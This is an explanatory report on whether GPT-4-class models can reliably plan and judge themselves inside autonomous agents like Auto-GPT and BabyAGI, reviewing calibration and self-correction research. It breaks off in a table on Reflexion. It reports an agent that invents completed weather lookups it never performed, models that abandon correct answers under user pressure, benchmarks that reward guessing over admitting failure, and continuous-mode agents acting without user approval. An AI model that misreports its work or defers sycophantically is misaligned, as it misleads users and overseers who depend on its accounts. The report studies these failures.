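# Can GPT-4-class language models serve as reliable reasoning cores for autonomous agents?

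## What is the claim, and how does an agent built on GPT-4 work?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, and the trained models can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did these tasks well enough that programmers soon wanted more from it than single answers. They wrote small programs that gave GPT-4 a goal, asked it for an action, carried out the action, gave it the result and then asked for the next action. A language model running inside such a program is called an agent. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompt (the text that the model continues), keeps a memory and connects the model to tools such as a web search.

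Two of these programs became famous that spring. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared the first version of BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March. Auto-GPT appeared on GitHub two days later, according to Digital Trends. Its developer was Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer using the name Significant Gravitas. The project, now spelled AutoGPT, describes its concept as fairly simple: "let an LLM decide what to do over and over", and feed the results back into the prompt.

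An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in who checks the model's replies. A person chatting with GPT-4 sees every reply, discards the bad ones and asks again. In an agent, the scaffold acts on each reply immediately, and the same model usually judges afterward whether the action was a good idea. The question is whether a GPT-4-class model can plan, act and judge reliably enough to work unsupervised.

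### One cycle of Auto-GPT

In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer who posts as stevenic worked out the main loop and ran it by hand through GPT-4, giving it the easy goal of writing a short story about flowers.

The prompt opens with a role ("Story-GPT") and the goal, followed by a list of constraints. The model has a short-term memory of about 4,000 words and should save anything important to files, it may use only the listed commands, and it gets "No user assistance". The twenty commands include searching the web, reading and writing files, running Python code, starting a helper agent, sending a tweet, doing nothing, and "task_complete", which shuts the program down. Instructions under the heading "Performance Evaluation" require the model to review every action, criticise its own behaviour, reflect on past decisions and finish in as few steps as possible. The last part requires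 the model to reply in JSON, a notation that other programs can read, with one block for "thoughts" (a thought, the reasoning, a plan, a criticism and a summary for the user) and one block for a single command.

GPT-4's first reply contained a seven-step plan that began with researching flowers and their meanings and ended with tweeting the finished story. The criticism line was a reminder to avoid plagiarism and clichés. The command was a web search for types of flowers and their meanings.

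The scaffold then reads the command out of the JSON, runs the search, and receives a list of meanings, such as purity for white roses and jealousy for yellow ones. It saves the model's reply and the search result together as one string of text. Then it builds the next prompt from the same fixed instructions, the stored memories and the recent conversation, and ends with the instruction to determine the next command. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy that another user captured on 18 April, has the memories near the end, under the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". GPT-4 retains nothing from one call to the next, so at each step it has no record of earlier events that the scaffold leaves out of the prompt.

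It therefore matters which memories the scaffold retrieves. The description page for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* lists a local file as the default memory store and several databases as alternatives. One of these databases, Pinecone, stores each text as a list of numbers, so the scaffold can fetch only the entries closest to the current situation.

On its second turn, GPT-4 started a helper agent, a separate call to a model, to think up story ideas. Its instructions to the helper left out the flower meanings it had just looked up. The criticism line in the same reply was about the danger of generating too many ideas. stevenic fixed the omission by adding a memory slot to the command, which GPT-4 then filled in correctly. Some steps later, after another helper had rated eight ideas, GPT-4 wrote a short Python program to find the highest rating. Sometimes it did nothing instead. stevenic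 saw no helper decision that the main model could not have made itself, and removed the helpers, which cut the number of model calls by about half.

By default, Auto-GPT paused after each action so that the user could approve the next command, approve a series of them, give feedback or quit. A "continuous mode" removed the pause, but Significant Gravitas advised against it in capital letters because the program might run forever or do things its user would never have authorised. The same page describes Auto-GPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously", which it did only in continuous mode.

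### One cycle of BabyAGI

BabyAGI is much smaller, with 105 lines of actual code by the count in *babyagi* (Nakajima, 2023). The program keeps a list of tasks and repeats four steps: it takes the first task off the list, sends it to the model to execute, stores the result, and has the model write new tasks and reorder the list. Execution, task creation and prioritisation each have their own prompt.

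The *BabyAGI User Guide* for LangChain, a library of components for building agents, shows a complete run. The objective is a weather report for San Francisco today, and the first task is to make a to-do list. The model answers with four items, which the scaffold passes to the task-creation prompt as the result of the "last completed task". The model then writes new tasks, and in another call the scaffold instructs it to put them in order without removing any. The resulting list has five entries.

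The first task on the list is to gather data on the expected temperature range. The program has no web access or other tools, but the model generates a reply stating that it has gathered the data and that the forecast is for 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The scaffold stores this as a result, and the list grows to nine tasks. The next task is to check current conditions, and the model generates a report of 65 degrees and clear skies, with a range of 60 to 70 for the day. The run stops there, without producing a weather report, because LangChain had capped it at three rounds. The two invented forecasts disagree.

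The disagreement arises because the scaffold retrieves the names of earlier tasks for the execution prompt, but not their results. The prompt therefore included the name of an earlier task about temperatures without the model's answer to it.

The invented temperatures cannot fairly be attributed to GPT-4, because LangChain's example names no model and BabyAGI's default was GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. A better model might well have replied that it could not see the weather, but the scaffold would still have stored that reply as the result of a completed task and moved on to the next one. Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima's original version did not carry out its responses either, and that other developers, including LangChain's team, then built versions that did.

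### Where the model judges itself

Self-evaluation, a model's judgement of whether its own output is correct or meets the goal, occurs at four points in such a loop. The two programs handle these points differently.

| Judgement | Auto-GPT | BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Which subtask comes next? | The model writes a plan and names one command in every reply | One call adds tasks, another reorders the list |
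| Did the last step work? | The model reads the result and writes a line of criticism | No check: the next prompt presents the task as completed |
| Has the agent met the goal? | The model issues "task_complete" and gives a reason | No check |
| Stop, or ask a person? | The user approves commands by default; in continuous mode the model runs on until it declares itself finished | The loop runs until it hits a cap or the user ends it |

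In the flower run, the criticism line, which looks like the safeguard here, did not identify what had gone wrong in any of the examples that stevenic reproduced. Each example was a caution about the next step (don't be derivative, don't be swayed by the ratings alone). stevenic found that the "reasoning" line helped but doubted that the criticism line was needed. Auto-GPT's developers later added an optional pass. According to the *Usage* page, the agent uses it to verify its own actions against its current goals and, if they do not match, writes better feedback for the next round. The user had to request this pass for each loop and pay for the extra text.

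Auto-GPT also relied on the model to decide when to stop. In a technical walk-through, sudoapps explained that in continuous mode the program exits "when GPT thinks it has achieved its goal". Auto-GPT had no command for asking the user a question, and its prompt included an instruction not to seek assistance. stevenic considered an "ask" command the key addition in a replacement prompt.

For some tasks the scaffold can bring in an external verifier, a check outside the model such as a test suite or a simulator. Auto-GPT had commands for writing tests and running code, so a programming task could at least produce an error message. A story about flowers produces nothing of the sort. Nor do most of the errands that people wanted to hand over in 2023, such as market research or growing a Twitter account. (The tests, too, would have been the model's own work.)

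### The claim and the early doubts

Seth Herd made an early case for these agents in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). He wrote that they use the model as "a central cognitive engine" that breaks a goal into subtasks, works on them, sets priorities and decides when each is "adequately well done". He thought it "very likely that they will dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM". The prospect alarmed Herd, who was writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

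He had two reasons. First, the loop adds executive function, reflection on one's own thoughts and memory of what happened earlier in the task, which human thinking relies on and a single call to a model lacks. Second, people had built the first versions in days, with GPT-4 writing BabyAGI's code, so improvements would probably come easily too.

Herd also called the existing programs "pretty limited and error-prone" and predicted that both the models and the scaffolds would improve in the near future. The failures of GPT-4 agents in 2023 are consistent with that prediction, but they refute a stronger claim that was circulating at the time and that the description pages encouraged, that GPT-4 already had the abilities and needed only a loop to use them.

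Most people who ran the programs were less impressed. They saw them get distracted, repeat the same steps and leave work unfinished. Market research was the most common success story, and GPT-4 could do most of that without being run in a loop. Even Significant Gravitas warned that Auto-GPT might do badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found that it did well to share their results.

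A commenter replying to Herd had spent several days with both programs and found it unexpectedly difficult to get any "useful multistep thinking" out of them. Even a series of blog posts from a ready-made list went off track, which the commenter had never seen happen that way in ordinary chat. The commenter suggested that chat users constantly give hints, reroll bad answers and reword misunderstood requests, and admitted to having underestimated how much those corrections helped. If so, some of the competence people had credited to GPT-4 came from the user, whom the agent loop removed.

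Another commenter drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that if GPT-4 could find its way in the world, even a crude scaffold should bring out that ability. In this commenter's view, Auto-GPT was more than enough, so its failure counted against the whole approach, at least until some later model. Someone who had spent a long time getting language models to run games of Dungeons & Dragons disagreed, placing the fault at least partly in the scaffold. They had found that small changes in how a program summarised earlier play made a large difference to the quality of the game. Auto-GPT pasted in up to 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of loosely related memories, which they thought could easily drown out the original instructions.

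Anecdotes could not settle that dispute, and measured results on whole tasks came only later. The BabyAGI code partly supports the second commenter, since no model can stay consistent with results it is never given. But the flower run also partly supports the first, because GPT-4 had the flower meanings in its context and still failed to pass them on, as a more capable model would have done.

The claim has three parts. For an agent to work unattended, the model must find the right next step often enough. It must also tell right steps from wrong ones, because no one else is checking them. And it must keep doing both throughout a long task, as old results fill the prompt and the original goal becomes a smaller share of the text.

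A model can have some of these abilities without the others, and an agent can sometimes work despite lacking one. Suppose a model gets 8 steps in 10 right and can redo any step it judges to be wrong, with the same chance of success the second time. If it notices every mistake, its success rate per step rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If it notices none, the rate stays at 0.8. If it flags half of its steps at random, the rate is also 0.8, and the agent has done extra work for no gain. Retrying helps only to the extent that the model can identify its failures. The roboticist Eric Jang's view that models criticise better than they generate carried so much weight in 2023 because, if it was right, an agent could start with mediocre steps and improve them through review.

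### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

"Knows when it is wrong" can refer to several abilities, and a model may have one without the others. If an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at seven, its base rate of success is 70%.

Suppose an agent gives a confidence of 70% on each of ten tasks and gets seven right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so the agent is perfectly calibrated on these tasks. But its confidence can't be used to identify the three failures, because it is the same for all ten tasks.

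What is missing is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. There is a simpler way to think of it. Pair every success with every failure, count the pairs in which the success got the higher confidence, and count a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

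Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. If every confidence is 70%, all 21 are ties, and the AUROC is 10.5 ÷ 21 = 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. A perfect score is 1.

If the agent instead states 90% confidence on the seven tasks that succeeded and 60% on the three that failed, the AUROC is 1 because every success ranks above every failure. A user who checks everything below 75% will catch all three failures. But calibration is worse, since tasks marked 60% never succeeded, tasks marked 90% always did, and the average stated confidence is 81% against an actual success rate of 70%. These estimates are still much better for an unattended agent. Someone with a record of past runs can correct numbers that are too high or too low, but no correction can separate successes from failures when all ten numbers are identical.

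Real models tend to fall between the extremes. Say the agent marks five tasks at 80%, and four succeed, and marks another five at 60%, and three succeed. It is again perfectly calibrated. Of the 21 pairs, 8 are in the right order, 10 are ties and 3 are in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 13 ÷ 21, or about 0.62. A person who reviews the five tasks marked at 60% will find two of the three failures but miss the one marked at 80%, and will spend time on three tasks that were fine.

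The reported accuracy of a model judging its own work should also be compared with the base rate, which is how often the agent succeeds. A judge that approves everything will be right on seven of these ten tasks. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten, the same judge will be right 90% of the time without ever catching a failure. BabyAGI is this kind of judge, because it labels whatever task it has just run the "last completed task".

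### Which models count as GPT-4-class

A GPT-4-class model is a language model about as capable as GPT-4 was at its release in March 2023. The term covers GPT-4 itself, its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and models of similar strength from other companies. It excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to write out long reasoning before answering.

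By late 2026 OpenAI has withdrawn most of its own models in this class. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). GPT-4o stayed available through the API, the service that agents and other programs use to call OpenAI's models. OpenAI removed the preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from the API on 26 March, as a developer noted in reply to its *Deprecation notice*. The largest withdrawal followed on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o among the models withdrawn, and Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported four days later that the old GPT-4 versions were off. The later versions of GPT-4o, the smaller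 GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-4.1 models remain. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both.

Developers now claim that much smaller models match GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model, so these claims rest on test scores, and a matching score on short questions is weak evidence that a model will match GPT-4 over a loop of fifty steps. OpenAI has also withdrawn the versions of GPT-4 that researchers used in many experiments on its self-evaluation, so nobody outside the company can now repeat those experiments on the same model.

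## Can a model tell whether its own answer is right?

In the simplest test of self-evaluation, a model answers one question, without tools or an agent loop, and then gives a probability that its answer is correct. Judging a whole task is harder because many steps have to be right, so a model that judges single answers badly is a poor choice for approving its own actions.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

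At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the question is multiple choice and the reply is a single letter, the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. On practice material for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

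The method fails when the model answers in its own words. The model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer, so a low probability for either wording doesn't mean the answer is likely to be wrong.

A second way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model to state one, from 0 to 100%, along with its answer. This works with any chat model on any question, and a scaffold can easily read the result. But the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities that the model computes.

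The third way is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten samples name Washington in one form or another, the confidence is 80%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this measure on models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even the small ones were well calibrated. Calibration can break when such a model is trained further to become an assistant, or when it reasons in writing before it answers. The paper's explanation is that agreement is a good guide when the spread of likely answers is settled before the model starts to write. This is a problem for agents like Auto-GPT, whose model writes out its reasoning and a plan before each command. Ten samples also take ten times as much computation as one,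 and all ten can share the same mistake.

### Asking a model about its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, which suggested that the models were better at comparing concrete options than at judging one by itself.

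They then had the model write a free-form answer to a question. A new prompt presented the result as a "proposed answer" and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gave to (A) is P(True), its confidence in that particular answer.

They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths problems and short Python programs. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples with correct verdicts made it reasonably calibrated, but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, though less so for long answers such as programs.

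The agents of 2023 had none of this help. Auto-GPT's prompt told the model to criticize itself but included no examples of past actions with correct verdicts on them.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge their own answers less accurately than answers written by others. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify. One reason they give is that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject. If a model could easily recognise an answer as wrong, it would probably not have produced it, so the errors that remain for self-evaluation tend to be difficult ones.

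Their second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before the model has proposed one. This took extra training. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They gave the model an additional output for the estimate and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. On new trivia questions it separated the two kinds well and was very well calibrated. Its AUROC on other kinds of question was much less even:

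| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration carried over to new tasks less well than ranking did. On story completion, the trivia-trained version gave low estimates to almost everything. On arithmetic it ranked the questions well, but its Brier score was 0.194, against 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the school maths problems, which were new to both versions, the broader training improved the ranking but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. A user who had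 learned to adjust the estimates upward would then have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

P(IK) seems to reflect a little self-knowledge as well as how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, which is useful for an agent that looks things up.

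### What later training does to calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two calibration plots that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Both cover multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. Auto-GPT's users got a later version that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards replies that people rate highly. The match was much worse in that version.

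The two stages of training reward different things. In pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, and the likelier one is right 70% of the time. A model that gives the likelier answer a probability of 90% averages a penalty of 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives it 70%. Because training lowers the penalty, it moves the model's probability towards the true rate.

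Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply all of a model's probabilities above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The slope of the penalty at s = 1 has the same size as the model's miscalibration at that threshold, which they call δ. If δ isn't zero, changing s slightly would reduce the penalty, and a well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left.

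Suppose the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the more likely of two answers is right 70% of the time. If the model picks that answer 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always picks the more likely answer, it earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability the model gives that answer towards 100%, even though the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

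Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their own models after training on human feedback. They largely fixed it by raising the "temperature", a setting that flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule, and one value worked for three different sets of questions. The training seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences without erasing the information in them, though the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature setting could repair. The correction applies to token probabilities, so it doesn't directly help an agent that writes its confidence out in words.

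Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun GPT-4's training with one stage changed, but researchers have compared training stages in small open models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated. The third, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model, where both reinforcement learning and training on pairs made calibration worse.

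The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested assistant models only inside this format, so they could not say how much of the miscalibration came from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. An agent's scaffold normally presents the model's earlier replies as the model's own. A developer could try attributing them to someone else, but the same paper notes that training on human feedback can also make models agree too readily with the user.

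### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues study why models often produce plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Imagine a collection of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

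rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

For birthdays, the fraction is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is small after pretraining. A model that sorts 10% of such statements incorrectly will therefore generate false ones at least about 20% of the time. Facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, are especially hard to sort. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

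A model could still avoid the falsehoods by replying "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which developers often use to test agents on real software faults. An agent that reports it could not fix a fault gets the same score there as one that submits a broken fix.

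They propose that tests state a threshold t in the instructions, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points if it answers, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, so a guess that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. The reasoning about incentives seems sound, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how far companies actually train their models towards these scores.

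### Finding the first mistake

A confidence score gives an agent little information about what went wrong. To fix its work, the agent also has to find the faulty step, and Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested that ability by itself in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first logical mistake in each. In one chain, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Such mistakes are not subtle. People without special expertise marked four of the five sets and agreed almost perfectly, while a program marked most of the fifth.

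GPT-4 was the best of the five models tested. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each step in a chain of reasoning, it identified the step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. Its accuracy was 43% when it reasoned about each step before giving a verdict, and 40% when it was given the whole chain in a single prompt.

As the prompts became more elaborate, the models also flagged more mistakes in chains that had none, because every extra check is another chance to flag something. Reasoning about each step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 65% to 91% on tracking shuffled objects but cut it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

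GPT-4 wasn't much better at judging whether the final answer was wrong. Since 85% of the final answers in this collection were wrong, a judge that rejected all of them would score 78 on the measure that Tyen and colleagues used. GPT-4 beat that score on two of the five puzzles when it read the whole chain at once, and on four with each of the two step-by-step methods. The step-by-step methods beat it by less than 8 points in all but one case. The exception was tracking shuffled objects, where GPT-4 scored 95 when it reasoned about each step. With the same method, it scored only 24 on logical deduction. GPT-4 was also judging another model's work, which should be easier than judging its own if Kadavath and colleagues are right.

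Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake in each of its own chains was, and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. The procedure also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. For the shuffled objects, they calculate that it would raise accuracy to 68.6% if the model started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if the model started at 99%.

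They estimated that on most of the puzzles, the gains exceed the losses once the mistake-finder is right about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time. They did not test GPT-4's repairs, so the claim that it can fix a mistake when given the correct location is extrapolated from PaLM 2.

Newer models do much better at this. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same chains to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and to several open reasoning models. They compare o3 with GPT-4's results on the whole chain. A fairer comparison includes GPT-4's best result from the three ways of prompting, although a user could not have known in advance which one to choose:

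| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35% | 44% | 64% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Completing brackets | 17% | 44% | 89% |

On shuffled objects the advantage almost disappears. On arithmetic and brackets o3 is still about twice as accurate as GPT-4. (The puzzles and their solutions have been public since 2023, so some of the gain could come from o3 having seen them in training.)

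von Recum and colleagues also planted wrong steps in the middle of open reasoning models' own chains and let the models carry on. The models usually still got to the right answer, on problems they had been able to solve before. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the chains without changing their content, fewer of these expressions appeared and accuracy fell.

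### "Are you sure?"

Expressing doubt is useful only if it comes at the right time. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) with an experiment they call FlipFlop. Ten models answered questions from seven tasks, on topics including science, logical fallacies and legal clauses. A simulated user then challenged each answer without offering new evidence, and the model either kept or changed it.

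When users challenged their answers, the models changed 46% of them on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Those averages cover five challenges, including pushy ones such as a user who claims to have a PhD in linguistics and disagrees. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and lost 8 points. GPT-4 was among the steadiest, changing 13% of its answers and losing 6 points over all five challenges.

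GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its original answers were right, so more than seven in ten of its changes gave up a correct answer. Out of 1,000 answers, it would change about 92 of the 884 right ones and 35 of the 116 wrong ones. Treated as a measure of confidence, whether GPT-4 keeps or changes an answer has an AUROC of about 0.60.

Some of the changes look more like a habit of switching in one direction than a reconsideration. When GPT-4 judged whether a text was factually consistent with its source, about 95% of its changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent". On the fallacy task, 77% were from "valid" to "invalid".

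Laban and colleagues attribute much of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user's apparent view. An agent reviewing its own work has no user to please, so the pushier challenges are probably a poor guide to how agents behave. But the scaffold's instructions reach the model as a message, much as a user's would, and the wording made a large difference. "I don't think so, are you sure?" led to changes in 57% of answers, about twice as many as the bare question. A stern self-criticism prompt may therefore only make an agent change its answers more often.

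The problem also gets worse as the agent becomes more accurate. If 95% of its steps are right and it reacts to a challenge as GPT-4 did, then of every 1,000 steps it will change about 99 that were right and 15 that were wrong. These figures don't show whether a model improves its answer when it has time to review it properly, but they are a reason not to let an agent overwrite a step just because it doubts it. The agent could still use its doubt to decide which steps to check with a test or a search.

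### Frontier models in 2026

Researchers now usually measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, asks each model for an answer and a percentage confidence in it. The researchers group the answers by stated confidence and calculate the calibration error, which is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. All the models they tested, including GPT-4o, had low accuracy and high calibration error.

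On a very hard exam, calibration error depends heavily on accuracy, so it can fall even if the model gets no better at telling when it is wrong. A model that always says it is 90% confident has an error of 87 points if it gets 3% of the questions right, and 40 points if it gets half of them right. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the error, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam's questions, and measured the accuracy and calibration error of eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original and revised versions.

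*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models with a human tester, using the Brier score, which measures how closely stated confidence matches whether the answers are right (lower is better). The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.7% of the questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. The human got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, about as good as the best model. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for giving every answer a confidence of 25% when a quarter of them are right.

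A model with high accuracy can still give little sign of which answers are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence, which in one condition was buried among other material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with 90 to 100% confidence. In that band, its average confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Because its confidence varied so little, it was a poor guide to which 18% were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers across a wider range of confidence. Its top band was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

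At the edge of what models can do, their stated probabilities of success are almost useless, although ranking problems by them still has some value. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, and none was below 50%. The model resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.71, though that figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The model resolved six of the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or higher, and three of the other 61. Attempting only the 26 it rated highest would have produced two-thirds of the successes with less than a third of the attempts.

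## Does a model improve its answer by reviewing it?

A model that judges its own answers badly could still improve them by revising, as long as it corrects more answers than it spoils. In March 2023, two research groups reported large gains from this kind of review, but later experiments showed that some of those gains came from how the groups had set up their tests.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts to have a single model write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback. The last two steps repeat up to four times, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, unless the feedback includes a signal to stop. The model has no tools and isn't told whether its answer is right. Revising under these conditions is called intrinsic self-correction.

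In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. Its feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the rewritten program uses the formula. The feedback prompt contains worked examples that steer the model towards specific comments like this one.

GPT-4's scores rose on all seven tasks, though by very different amounts:

| Task | GPT-4's first answer | After Self-Refine |
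|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given words in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

These scores measure different things. For conversation, they are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred each version. In their own blind comparison, the researchers preferred the refined reply 48% of the time and the original 20%.

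Reviewing its answers improved GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points in maths, the task closest to an agent's problem because an answer is either right or wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When Madaan and colleagues let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, its accuracy reached 93.8%.

Of 35 failed revisions of maths answers and programs, 33% failed because the feedback misidentified where the error was, and 61% because it suggested a bad fix. Only 6% failed because the model mishandled good feedback.

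### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent review a whole attempt and then start again. After each attempt, an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the reflection to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most three.

In a text game set in a house, one task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp there, but nothing happened. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went there and finished the task.

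The evaluator differed from task to task:

| Task | How the agent learned that it had failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | A rule that caught repeated actions and attempts of over 30 actions | 130 of 134 tasks solved within 12 attempts, with GPT-3 |
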